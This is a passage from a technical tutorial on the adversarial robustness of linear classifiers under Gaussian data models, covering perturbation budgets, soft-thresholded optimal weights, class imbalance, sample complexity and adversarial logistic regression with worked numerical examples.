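Shi and Ding allow some movement in the true direction but limit it separately. A *strong-adversarial example* changes the prediction with a perturbation of l2 norm at most ε that moves the input by no more than a cap c in the direction of μ. For independent features of standard deviation σ, the error rate of the optimal classifier is

Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − c)/σ),

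which doesn't depend on ε as long as ε is at least c. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖₂ is 4, σ is 1, ε is 5.7 and c is 1.2. The optimal classifier's error rate is then 0.26%, compared with 96% if the adversary can spend the whole budget in the direction of μ.

A trained classifier is seldom this close to optimal. If its weights tilt away from μ by an angle θ, the adversary can also exploit the tilt, and the margin becomes

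[(‖μ‖₂ − c) cos θ − √(ε² − c²) sin θ]/σ

whenever the cap is small enough to restrict the attack. With the numbers above, a tilt of 30° gives a natural risk of only 0.03% but an error rate of 64% under attack. And because ε grows as √d when it is a fixed fraction of the noise, the tilt has to shrink faster than 1/√d for the classifier to approach the optimal error rate.

Shi and Ding tested the formulas on linear support vector machines, each trained on 4,000 examples with 361 features, and the simulated error rates matched the predicted ones. When only one feature carried the signal, keeping the ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero brought the error rate under attack close to optimal. The same method failed when the signal was spread evenly over all the features. They conclude that a defence needs human knowledge of the problem, and that ordinary adversarial examples shouldn't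 be a concern in practice. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second holds only if changing the features changes the true label, which is not the case for disguised malware.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* removes the allowance and requires the adversary to leave the true score unchanged. In its basic setting, a true linear rule labels Gaussian inputs, and a second linear classifier learns from n examples with d features, where n and d grow in proportion. The paper proves the formula above, a minimum over ν, and shows that restricting the adversary is equivalent to shrinking its budget. For the uneven classifier, the minimum is 40 and the full l1 norm is 62, so a label-preserving budget of 0.3 does as much damage as an ordinary budget of 0.19.

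More training data lowers both kinds of robust risk, and the label-preserving kind falls faster as the learned weights approach the true ones. In this setting, the learned weights never exactly match the true ones with finite data, so some label-preserving attacks always remain. In high dimensions, an adversary can exploit this mismatch even with a budget that shrinks as 1/√d relative to each feature's standard deviation.

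The paper also varies the number of observed features while keeping the number of hidden factors behind them fixed. Over the plotted range, adding features lowered the total label-preserving error but raised the part caused by the attack, so the improvement came entirely from fewer errors on unattacked inputs. A small neural network showed the same pattern. The theory predicts that both trends eventually reverse. On real images, whether the total error rose or fell depended on the amount of training data.

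These error rates are lower bounds on the harm from label-preserving changes, because the definition excludes some of those changes. For example, it excludes a perturbation that lowers the odds of the correct class from 1,000:1 to 900:1, even though the label stays the same. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) impose the same condition in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, a study of how closely a classifier should fit its training data.

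### Other limits on the adversary

The features that an l-infinity adversary exploits may be the safest against a different adversary. The table compares two classifiers in the running example, one that uses only the strong feature and one that gives all 401 features a weight of 1.

| What the adversary may do | Strong feature only | All features, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% | 0.10% |
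| Move every feature by 0.3 | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Make a change with l2 norm 1 | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Change any one feature without limit | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the strong feature with one of 49 weak ones | almost 100% | 0.10% |

Under an l2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation is δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, which lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₂. If the features are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the score has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so every classifier's standardised margin falls by the same ε/σ. Among linear classifiers with no intercept, the one with the lowest natural risk therefore also has the lowest robust risk, and weak features that reduce natural risk also reduce robust risk.

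An **l1 budget** limits the total size of the changes. The adversary uses all of it on the feature with the largest weight, and the loss is ε times that weight. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature is +1 or −1. They prove that no classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over two adversaries, one with an l-infinity budget of 2η and one with an l1 budget of 2.

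To see why, suppose the l1 adversary flips the strong feature of every input in class +1, and the l-infinity adversary reverses the weak features of every input in class −1. Both adversaries produce inputs whose strong feature usually indicates −1 and whose weak features indicate +1. The two sets of inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds if the classes are swapped.

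**A few features without limit.** An adversary that can change a few features by any amount resembles someone who changes a few words in a text or puts a sticker on a road sign. If a linear classifier has even one non-zero weight, the adversary can move that feature far enough to produce any score, so the robust risk is 100%. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives the figure as 50%, but only a classifier that ignores its input has a robust risk that low.

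The proposed solution is truncation. If the adversary can change k features, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products so that extreme values don't affect the sum, and adds up the rest. If the 400 weak features have equal weights and the adversary can change five of them, its best attack is to make the five largest products hugely negative. Truncation discards those five and the five largest that remain, so the sum loses its ten largest original products, which total about 25, compared with a mean sum of 60. Truncation reduces the robust risk from 100% to roughly 4% and hardly changes the natural risk.

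Delgosha and colleagues also discard some features before truncating. In one of their examples, the best choice under their bound is to remove the strongest feature, because the adversary would otherwise target it. When all features are equally informative and their combined signal stays fixed as d grows, truncation almost cancels the attack if k is well below √d, but no classifier does better than guessing if k is well above √d. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the approach to other kinds of noise by truncating each feature's likelihood contribution instead of its weighted value.

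Shifting or rotating an image moves its contents to different pixels. Tramèr and Boneh model this as an adversary who can move the strong feature to one of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49. The strong-feature classifier then reads a weak feature instead, and at least one of the 49 weak features is almost certain to have the wrong sign. A classifier that weights all features equally is unaffected, because swapping two features doesn't change their sum.

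An adversary can also combine the two attacks. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues prove in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) that no linear classifier without an intercept can be more than 50% accurate against the combined attack in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Their theorem assumes an l-infinity budget of 2η, at least 24 features, η of at least 1/√d, and a strong feature that can move to d/8 positions. They found a similar weakness in a neural network trained on handwritten digits to resist l-infinity attacks. It was 93% accurate against those attacks, 0.6% accurate against rotations and shifts, and 0.02% accurate against both together.

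## Choosing weights that minimise robust risk

At a budget of 0.1, the natural weights in the running example have a robust risk of 3.0%, and the strong feature alone has a robust risk of 2.9%. Weights of 1.9 on the strong feature and 0.05 on each weak one reduce the robust risk to 1.6%, the lowest any classifier can achieve at this budget. A short calculation gives these weights.

### Soft-thresholding the means

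Suppose the features are independent, each with standard deviation σ, and the classes are equally common. The margin under attack is

(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂),

and we want the weights that make it as large as possible. As before, only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

The numerator has one term per feature, w_jμ_j − ε|w_j|. Whatever the size of w_j, its best sign is the sign of μ_j, which makes the term

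|w_j| (|μ_j| − ε).

If |μ_j| is at most ε, this term can't be positive. Setting w_j to zero then reduces the denominator without lowering the numerator. So feature j should get no weight, as long as some other feature keeps the numerator positive.

Now define a vector s. If |μ_j| is above ε, s_j is μ_j moved towards zero by ε. Otherwise s_j is zero. With the best signs and the useless features removed, the numerator is w·s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·s is at most ‖w‖₂‖s‖₂, and the two are equal when w is a positive multiple of s. The best weights are therefore w = s, and

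best robust margin = ‖s‖₂/σ.

The step from μ to s is soft-thresholding. At a budget of 0.2, for example, it turns the means (1, −0.5, 0.1) into the weights (0.8, −0.3, 0). Dobriban and colleagues prove that soft-thresholding gives the best linear weights, including when one class is more common than the other.

Minimising robust risk means shrinking the large means as well as dropping the small ones. The attack reduces the size of a large mean to |μ_j| − ε but leaves the feature's noise unchanged, so the feature's weight should match the signal that remains.

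If every mean is at most ε in size, s is zero and no choice of weights does better than guessing.

When the features have different standard deviations σ_j, the same argument gives weights of s_j/σ_j². The standard deviation affects the size of a nonzero weight, but not which weights are zero. The strong but non-robust feature from earlier, with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.05, has zero weight at a budget of 0.3. If each feature has its own budget, that budget is its threshold.

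### The running example

At ε = 0.1, soft-thresholding gives the strong feature a weight of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and each of the 400 weak features a weight of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. The squared weights add up to 3.61 + 400 × 0.0025 = 4.61, so the robust margin is √4.61 ≈ 2.15. The table shows the same calculation for other values of ε, and its last two columns give the robust risks of the two simpler classifiers.

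| Budget ε | Best weights (strong, weak) | Natural risk | Robust risk | Robust risk, w = μ | Robust risk, strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0.15 | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.016% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.95, 0.10 | 0.020% | 0.26% | 0.30% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9, 0.05 | 0.08% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.14 | 1.86, 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.07% | 11.5% | 3.14% |
| 0.15 | 1.85, 0 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.7, 0 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 94% | 4.5% |

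Weak features are worth keeping whenever their means exceed the budget, even slightly. At ε = 0.14, the attack reduces each weak mean to 0.01, and keeping all 400 weak features lowers the robust risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. But it also cuts the natural risk from 2.3% to 1.0%.

Most of the loss in robust margin comes from the first half of the budget. Raising ε from 0 to 0.15 lowers the best robust margin from 3.61 to 1.85, but raising it further to 0.3 lowers the margin only to 1.7. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that once the adversary has erased a feature, a larger budget does no more harm through that feature.

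In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) study a similar data set, with one strong feature of mean 1 and d weak ones of mean η, all with standard deviation σ. At a budget of 2η, the best linear classifier uses only the strong feature. If σ is at most (1 − 2η)/3 and d is at least 3/η², this classifier is more than 99% accurate under attack, while the one with natural weights is less than 1% accurate.

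They also consider an attacker who tampers with the training data by moving every input 0.3 per feature towards its correct class. In the running example, the means in the training data become 2.3 and 0.45. Soft-thresholding them at 0.3 gives 2 and 0.15, which are the natural weights, with a robust risk of 94% on untampered data. To remove the weak features, the learner would need a threshold of 0.45, the sum of the attacker's budget and the true weak mean. If the attacker instead moves the inputs away from their correct class, the weak means become −0.15, and a threshold of 0.3 still removes them.

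With untampered training data, adversarial training and soft-thresholding have the same target weights. Dobriban and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier with no intercept, weights in the direction of s minimise the expected value of any strictly decreasing loss on attacked inputs. When the l2 norm of the weights is fixed, their direction changes only the mean of the attacked score's distribution, so the expected loss is lowest in the direction with the highest mean.

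### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the weight on one affects how much noise another adds, so we can't choose the weights one at a time. It is easier to start with the adversary. Suppose the adversary subtracts a fixed vector z from every input in class +1 and adds it to every input in class −1, where no entry of z is larger than ε. The class means are then μ − z and −(μ − z), and the lowest possible error rate on the shifted data is Φ(−D), where

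D² = (μ − z)′ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z).

D is half the distance between the class means, measured relative to the noise. A gap in a direction with little noise counts for more than an equal gap in a noisy direction. The adversary wants the z that makes D smallest, which is a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The best weights against this adversary are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

and the lowest robust risk is Φ(−D). Dan and colleagues state the solution in this form, simplifying an earlier theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues.

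For independent features with equal variance, the best z_j is μ_j clipped to [−ε, ε], so μ − z is the soft-thresholded mean, as before. This adversary cancels the weak features' means but doesn't reverse them. Reversing them would make the features informative again, and a classifier chosen for the shifted data could use them with negative weights.

A proposed solution is easy to check. At the optimum, z_j is ε wherever w_j is positive and −ε wherever w_j is negative. z_j can lie between these values only where w_j is zero.

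In the earlier correlated example, the two features have means 1 and 0.8, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and the budget is 0.2. For any shifted first mean m₁, D is smallest when the shifted second mean is 0.99m₁, and D then equals m₁. The adversary therefore lowers the first mean as far as possible, to 0.8, and shifts the second by only 0.008, to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The formula for the weights gives (0.8, 0), so all the weight goes to the first feature.

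Ignoring the correlation and using the soft-thresholded means (0.8, 0.6) as weights does not minimise robust risk here. Neither does soft-thresholding the means and then multiplying by Σ⁻¹.

| Weights for the correlated pair | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural weights | 4.7% | 76% |
| Soft-thresholded means | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| Σ⁻¹ times the soft-thresholded means | 4.8% | 81% |
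| First feature only (optimal) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The second shortcut does even worse than the natural weights because it assumes that the adversary lowers both means by 0.2. Its weight on the second feature is still negative, so the adversary actually raises that feature.

When the budget ε is below about 0.095, the best second weight is still negative, because cancelling the shared noise lowers the robust risk more than the added exposure to the adversary raises it. At ε = 0.05, for example, the best weights have a ratio of 1 to −0.83 and a robust risk of 12.6%, compared with 14.0% for the natural weights and 17.1% for the first feature alone.

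Correlation also makes weak features above the budget less useful. If the 400 weak features in the running example have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their best weight at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. Keeping them then lowers the robust risk only from 2.87% to 2.83%, whereas it falls to 1.6% when they are independent.

### Why a nonlinear classifier can't do better

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the solution above minimises robust risk among all classifiers, not just linear ones. Dan and colleagues give a shorter proof, which starts from the adversary's best shift z.

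**Step 1.** For any classifier, the adversary can apply the shift z to every input, so the classifier's robust risk is at least its natural risk on the shifted data.

**Step 2.** On the shifted data, no classifier has a natural risk below Φ(−D).

**Step 3.** The linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) has robust risk exactly Φ(−D). The condition on the signs of z and w gives w·z = ε‖w‖₁, so the shift z is the worst attack on this classifier. After the attack, the signed score has mean w·(μ − z) = D² and standard deviation D, so the margin is D.

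The published versions assume equally common classes. For unequal classes, Dobriban and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is the best of all classifiers only when a single mean is non-zero, and otherwise compare it only with other linear classifiers. But the three steps also work for unequal classes if we replace Φ(−D) with the lowest natural risk for the shifted data at the actual class sizes, and add the matching intercept to the linear classifier. This linear classifier is therefore the best of all classifiers for unequal classes too.

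The argument requires Gaussian classes with the same covariance, since otherwise the best classifier for the shifted data may not be linear. This is why Nakkiran's features, which take only the values +1 and −1, allow a nonlinear defence. The set of permitted changes must also be convex and symmetric. A limit on the *number* of changed features isn't convex, so truncation can beat every linear classifier there.

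The question is partly open for three classes. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that a linear score with two thresholds is still best when the classes lie along a line, and they prove this for l2 perturbations if the middle class is rare enough.

They also found that the best thresholds can jump as the budget grows. Suppose a single feature has means of −2, 0 and 2 in three equally common classes, with variance 1. For small budgets the best thresholds are −1 and 1. At a budget of about 0.41, it becomes better never to predict the middle class, because the adversary can push so many inputs from that class across a threshold. The natural risk then jumps from 21% to 35%, but the robust risk does not jump.

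### When natural accuracy must be given up

For independent features with equal variance, soft-thresholding multiplies each mean above the budget by 1 − ε/|μ_j|. If all the non-zero means are the same size, this factor is the same for each, so the weights keep their direction and one classifier minimises both natural and robust risk. If the sizes differ, small means shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the direction changes and no classifier can minimise both risks.

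Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the conflict to a mismatch between the shapes of the budget and the noise. Noise of equal variance in every feature is spherical, while an l-infinity budget is a cube. When the two shapes match, as with spherical noise and an l2 budget, the best shift is proportional to μ, so the conflict disappears for equally common classes.

Someone who cares about both risks can choose a compromise. For weights of a fixed l2 norm, the natural margin is proportional to w·μ and the robust margin to w·μ − ε‖w‖₁. Any weighted average of the two has the form w·μ − t‖w‖₁ for some t between 0 and ε. So the best linear compromises come from soft-thresholding the means at t instead of ε. In the running example with a budget of 0.3, they are:

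| Threshold t | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 46% |
| 0.12 | 0.24% | 24% |
| 0.14 | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.15 or more | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Accepting a natural risk of 1.0% instead of 0.016% removes most of the robust risk. The last step, from 0.14 to 0.15, more than doubles the natural risk but lowers the robust risk by only four points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If fewer than about a quarter of inputs come from an adversary, t = 0.14 gives fewer errors overall than t = 0.15. (The trade-off is gentler than the limit Tsipras and colleagues prove for their data, partly because the strong feature here is more reliable.)

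### Unequal class sizes

Suppose class +1 makes up a fraction π of the inputs and the features are independent with variance 1. The best weights are still s, and Dobriban and colleagues show that the best intercept is

b = ½ ln(π/(1 − π)).

As the perturbation budget grows, the weights shrink but the intercept stays the same. The intercept therefore has more influence on the prediction, and the classifier favours the common class more strongly.

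This creates a trade-off even with a single feature. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, ‖μ‖₂ is 1, class +1 makes up 20% of the inputs and the budget is 0.5. With one feature, the classifier predicts +1 when the feature exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is 0.69 without an adversary and 1.39 with one.

| | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risk | 11.2% | 13.7% |
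| Robust risk | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Natural error rate, rare class | 38% | 65% |
| Natural error rate, common class | 4.5% | 0.9% |

Moving the threshold lowers the robust risk by about two percentage points, but the classifier then misclassifies almost two-thirds of the rare class even without an attack. The gain is also small compared with the trivial rule of always predicting the common class, which has a robust risk of 20%. When the rare class matters, as it usually does in fraud detection or medical screening, the overall robust risk is a poor guide to the best threshold.

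### When one class is noisier

Robust training can also harm a class that is equally common but noisier. Xu and colleagues found that adversarially training a neural network on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of cats and cars, raised its natural error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% on cats but only from 1.8% to 6.1% on cars.

To explain this, they analyse a model with d independent features, all with class means η and −η. The noise has standard deviation Kσ in class +1 and σ in class −1, with K above 1. All the features are alike, so the best linear classifier gives each a weight of 1, and this remains true under attack as long as ε is below η. Only the intercept changes. Without an adversary, the best intercept is

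b = g(η) = dη(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K √( 4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + dσ²q ), where q = 2 ln K/(K² − 1).

The attack moves the class means to η − ε and −(η − ε), so the best intercept under attack is g(η − ε). Xu and colleagues prove that g is increasing, so the robust intercept is always lower than the natural one. A lower intercept makes the classifier predict −1 more often, which raises the natural error rate of the noisier class, +1, and lowers that of class −1.

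The error rates follow from two quantities, A = 2√d η/((K² − 1)σ) and B, which is the same expression with η − ε in place of η:

| | Noisier class (+1) | Other class (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risk, natural intercept | Φ(−KA + √(A² + q)) | Φ(A − K√(A² + q)) |
| Robust risk, robust intercept | Φ(−KB + √(B² + q)) | Φ(B − K√(B² + q)) |
| Natural risk, robust intercept | Φ(−KB + √(B² + q) − √d ε/(Kσ)) | Φ(B − K√(B² + q) − √d ε/σ) |

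Suppose there are 100 features with η = 0.4, σ = 1 and K = 3, and the perturbation budget is 0.2. The sum of the features then has mean 40 and standard deviation 30 in the noisier class, and mean −40 and standard deviation 10 in the other. Without an attack, the best boundary for the sum is at −16, closer to the mean of the less noisy class because that class has a smaller spread. The attack moves the means to 20 and −20, which puts the less noisy class's mean only 4 below that boundary. The best boundary therefore moves to −3, which increases the error in the noisier class.

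| | Boundary at −16 (natural) | Boundary at −3 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risk, noisier class | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Natural risk, other class | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Robust risk, noisier class | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| Robust risk, other class | 34.9% | 4.7% |
| Average robust risk | 23.2% | 13.3% |

The robust boundary increases both the natural and the robust risk of the noisier class. Average robust risk falls only because the other class's robust risk drops enough to outweigh this increase.

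Someone who wants equal protection for both classes can instead place the boundary at −10, where each class has a robust risk of 15.9%. The average robust risk is then 2.6 percentage points higher. Xu and colleagues pursue a similar aim for neural networks by limiting how far each class's error rates may exceed the average.

In this model, accuracy on the other class improves, whereas on CIFAR-10 the error rate rose for every class. Xu and colleagues account for the difference by adding many weak features with means below the perturbation budget. A robust classifier drops these features, which raises the error rates of both classes, with the larger increase still in the noisier class.

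A more serious limitation is that the model includes only linear classifiers. The two classes have different covariances, so a nonlinear classifier can do much better. In the example with 100 features, inputs have an l2 norm of about 30 in the noisier class and about 11 in the other, and the adversary can change this norm by at most 2. A classifier that predicts +1 whenever the norm is above 18 would make fewer than one error in 100,000 in either class, with or without the attack. The unfairness in the model therefore comes from restricting the classifier to be linear, and the model is not evidence that robustness itself requires unfairness.

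## Learning robust weights from limited data

The best weights depend on the class means, which a learner must estimate from examples. Every estimate contains some error, so even a feature unrelated to the label gets a small weight. An l-infinity adversary can exploit all these small weights at once.

### Fragility from useless features

The simplest learning rule is averaging. The learner multiplies the features of each of n labelled examples by the label y and uses the averages as weights. Each weight then equals the true mean μ_j plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ/√n. A useless feature has a mean of zero, so its weight is pure error, with an average size of

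σ√(2/(πn)).

Together, m useless features add m times this amount to the l1 norm, because errors of opposite sign don't cancel in a sum of absolute values. The errors partly cancel in the score, so they add noise with a standard deviation of only σ²√(m/n) there.

Suppose we add 10,000 useless features with variance 1 to the running example and estimate the weights by averaging 1,000 examples. The weight on a useless feature is typically 0.025, compared with 0.15 on a weak feature. The table shows what each group of features contributes at a budget of 0.1.

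| | Strong feature | 400 weak features | 10,000 useless features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed score, training examples | 4 | 9.4 | 10 | 23.4 |
| Mean signed score, new examples | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| Loss to the adversary | 0.2 | 6 | 25.2 | 31.4 |
| Variance | 4 | 9.4 | 10 | 23.4 |

The natural margin is 13/√23.4 ≈ 2.7, so the natural risk is 0.36%. Under attack, the margin falls to −3.8 and the robust risk is 99.99%.

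The useless features seem to be the most informative group on the training examples because the weights have fit the noise in those examples. A group's signal should therefore be measured on held-out examples.

More data helps natural risk much sooner than robust risk:

| Labelled examples | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.026% | 62% |
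| 100,000 | 0.017% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 4.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.016% | 3.0% |

The useless features' share of the loss falls only as 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data.

Soft-thresholding the averages from the same 1,000 examples at 0.1 leaves non-zero weights on only about 16 of the 10,000 useless features. The robust risk drops to 2.0%, close to the lowest possible 1.6%, and the natural risk to 0.11%. This works because the budget is about three times the error in each average.

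With only 100 examples, the estimation error is as large as the budget. Thresholding at 0.1 then leaves nearly a third of the useless features in place, and the robust risk is 99.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.4 removes almost every feature except the strong one and gives a robust risk of 2.9%. So with little data, the best threshold can be well above the budget, because it has to remove estimation error too.

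### How many examples robustness needs

The useless features in that example are easy to remove because their means are zero. Schmidt and colleagues asked how much data a learner needs when every feature matters, and Carmon and colleagues restated the answer in a convenient notation. There are d independent features with ‖μ‖₂² = d, so a typical mean has size 1, and the noise variance is

σ² = √(n₀d).

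The number n₀ sets the difficulty of the ordinary problem. Averaging n₀ labelled examples is enough for a natural risk of at most one third. The perturbation budget is below ½.

We can see roughly where the extra cost of robustness comes from by calculating the margin of the averaged weights. Their product with μ is about d, and their squared length is about d + dσ²/n, where the second part is estimation error. The natural margin is therefore about

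1/√( √(n₀/d) + n₀/n ).

When d is much larger than n₀, the first term under the root is tiny, and the margin is close to √(n/n₀) until n becomes very large. The attack can lower the margin by at most ε√d/σ, which here equals ε(d/n₀)^¼. The margin exceeds this loss once n is larger than about

n₀ × ε²√(d/n₀).

The factor ε²√(d/n₀) is the gap between the number of examples used for ordinary learning, n₀, and the number used for robust learning, and it grows with the number of features, d. Carmon and colleagues prove that if this factor is large enough, n₀ × 4ε²√(d/n₀) examples bring the expected robust risk down to 0.1% or less.

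For example, with n₀ = 10, ten million features, a budget of 0.25 and means drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the attack lowers the margin by about 6.3, regardless of the number of examples.

| Labelled examples | Natural margin | Natural risk | Robust margin | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 16% | −5.3 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.08% | −3.2 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | almost 0% | 3.2 | 0.06% |

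Someone who checked only natural accuracy would probably stop collecting data at 100 examples.

### Why a cleverer method can't avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers every learning method, including nonlinear ones. In the notation above, if

n ≤ n₀ × ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d),

the expected robust risk is at least ½(1 − 1/d), barely better than guessing. The expectation averages over means drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, so the bound doesn't rule out better results on data with special structure, such as the 10,000 useless features.

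The proof uses the best estimate of μ given the n training examples, whose jth coordinate is the sum of the values yx_j divided by σ² + n. With few examples, all d coordinates are close to zero. If none exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract this estimate from inputs in class +1 and add it to inputs in class −1. Given only the training data, the perturbed inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. The adversary needs only the training data to compute this perturbation, which works against every learning method.

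A typical estimate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), but the attack requires even the largest of the d estimates to stay within the budget. This requirement introduces the log d, which weakens the bound considerably. In the example with ten million features, the simplified formula rules out success only for four or fewer examples, while the exact version in the paper gives a robust risk of at least 48% for 18 or fewer. Averaging needs several hundred examples, so a better method might still succeed in this case with a number of examples in the wide range between.

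The gap also disappears for very small ε. Schmidt and colleagues show that when a single example suffices for ordinary learning, it also suffices for robust learning if ε is at most ¼d^(−¼), which is about 0.004 for ten million features.

The shape of the noise can also change how many examples robust learning needs, even when ordinary learning is equally easy. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, much as in Nakkiran's example. One training example is again enough for a low natural risk, and linear classifiers still need on the order of √d examples (up to a logarithm) to be robust at budgets close to the features' small means. But a classifier that rounds the features first needs only one training example to be robust at any budget below 1.

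### Unlabelled examples can replace most of the labels

The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues use self-training. They train a classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to predict labels for many unlabelled ones, and then average the unlabelled examples using those predicted labels.

Wrong guesses do little harm. If a fraction e < 1/2 of the guesses is wrong, each wrong label cancels a right one, so the average signal is (1 − 2e)μ. This is shorter than μ but points in the same direction, and only the direction of the weights affects predictions. The noise still averages out as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

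In the example, ten labelled examples give a classifier that is wrong 16% of the time, so the signal shrinks to 0.68 of its length. The learner then needs 1/0.68² ≈ 2.2 times as many examples as with true labels. Ten labelled examples and about 2,150 unlabelled ones do as well as 1,000 labelled ones. (The general theorem is more cautious and requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as its labelled counterpart.)

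Unlabelled data is less useful when some of it is irrelevant. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant examples. When half of the data is irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

Carmon and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural networks. On a data set of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The training method still has to target robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary self-training with 500,000 extra images reached 96.4% natural accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

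### How fast the remaining error disappears

Averaging works in the model of Schmidt and colleagues because the naturally optimal weights there are also robust, which is not true in general. Dan and colleagues point out that the average converges to μ, so its robust risk levels off above the minimum even with unlimited data. In one of their simulations, the budget is 0.1, one feature has a mean of 1.1, and the other 49 have means equal to the budget. The formulas give the averaged weights a limiting robust risk of 19.9%, compared with 15.9% for the best weights.

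Their own method estimates both the means and the covariance matrix from the data, then substitutes them into the formula for the best weights, w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Write M for the best possible robust margin. The method's excess risk, meaning its robust risk minus the lowest possible, is at most of order

M e^(−M²/2) × d/n.

Apart from lower-order terms in M, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all Gaussian problems with the same M. Doubling the data therefore halves the excess risk.

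The same kind of rate holds for ordinary classification, with the natural margin in place of M. The robust margin is smaller than the natural margin, so the exponential factor is larger in the robust case. In the running example at a budget of 0.1, the best natural margin squared is 13 and the best robust margin squared is 4.61. Ignoring constants, the excess robust risk is then e^((13 − 4.61)/2) ≈ 66 times the excess natural risk for the same amount of data.

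The rate applies to data sets with many more examples than features. With fewer examples than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the method fails. The learner then has to assume some structure. For example, assuming that the features are independent turns the method into soft-thresholding the averages.

### Adversarial logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids estimating the covariance matrix at all. Adversarial training minimises the corrected logistic loss from earlier, averaged over the training examples:

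(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))).

This function is convex in w and b, so a solver can find the minimum without generating any adversarial examples.

It resembles logistic regression with an ordinary l1 penalty, a standard method for keeping weights small, which minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖₁.

The difference is whether the l1 norm is inside the loss or added to it. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the term inside the loss can disappear once the model classifies the attacked examples confidently, while the added penalty stays just as strong.

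We can make this precise by asking when a weight stays at zero. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on example i, after the attack in the adversarial case. Examples with a large pᵢ have the most influence on the fit. In adversarial training, feature j keeps a zero weight when

| Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ / Σᵢ pᵢ | ≤ ε.

The left side is an average of the feature's signed values, weighted toward the difficult examples. This average has to exceed the budget, much as the feature's mean has to exceed ε in the Gaussian solution. With the added penalty, the right side becomes λ/p̄, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. This threshold rises as the model becomes more confident.

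With λ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 before training, when every pᵢ is 0.5. If the average pᵢ fell to 0.01, the threshold would rise to 5, and even the strong feature of the running example, with its mean of 2, would be unlikely to meet it. So no single value of λ corresponds to a given budget throughout training.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this with neural networks on handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but even an l1 penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%. They also warned that when a model is too simple to fit the attacked data, the adversarial term doesn't fade, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

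### A procedure for fitting the weights

1. **Scale the features and keep track of the budget.** Standardising the features often helps the solver, but each feature's budget has to be rescaled with it, so the loss uses the weighted l1 norm.

2. **Fix the budget for evaluation.** It should describe what the attacker can do, and it should stay the same while everything else varies.

3. **Minimise the adversarial loss for several settings.** Useful ones to vary are the training budget, which can differ from the evaluation budget, and the strength of a ridge penalty λ‖w‖₂². The l1 norm has a kink at zero that can trouble simple solvers. Writing w = u − v, with no negative entries in u or v, and replacing ‖w‖₁ with the sum of all their entries removes the kink. The minimum stays the same, and solvers can set weights exactly to zero.

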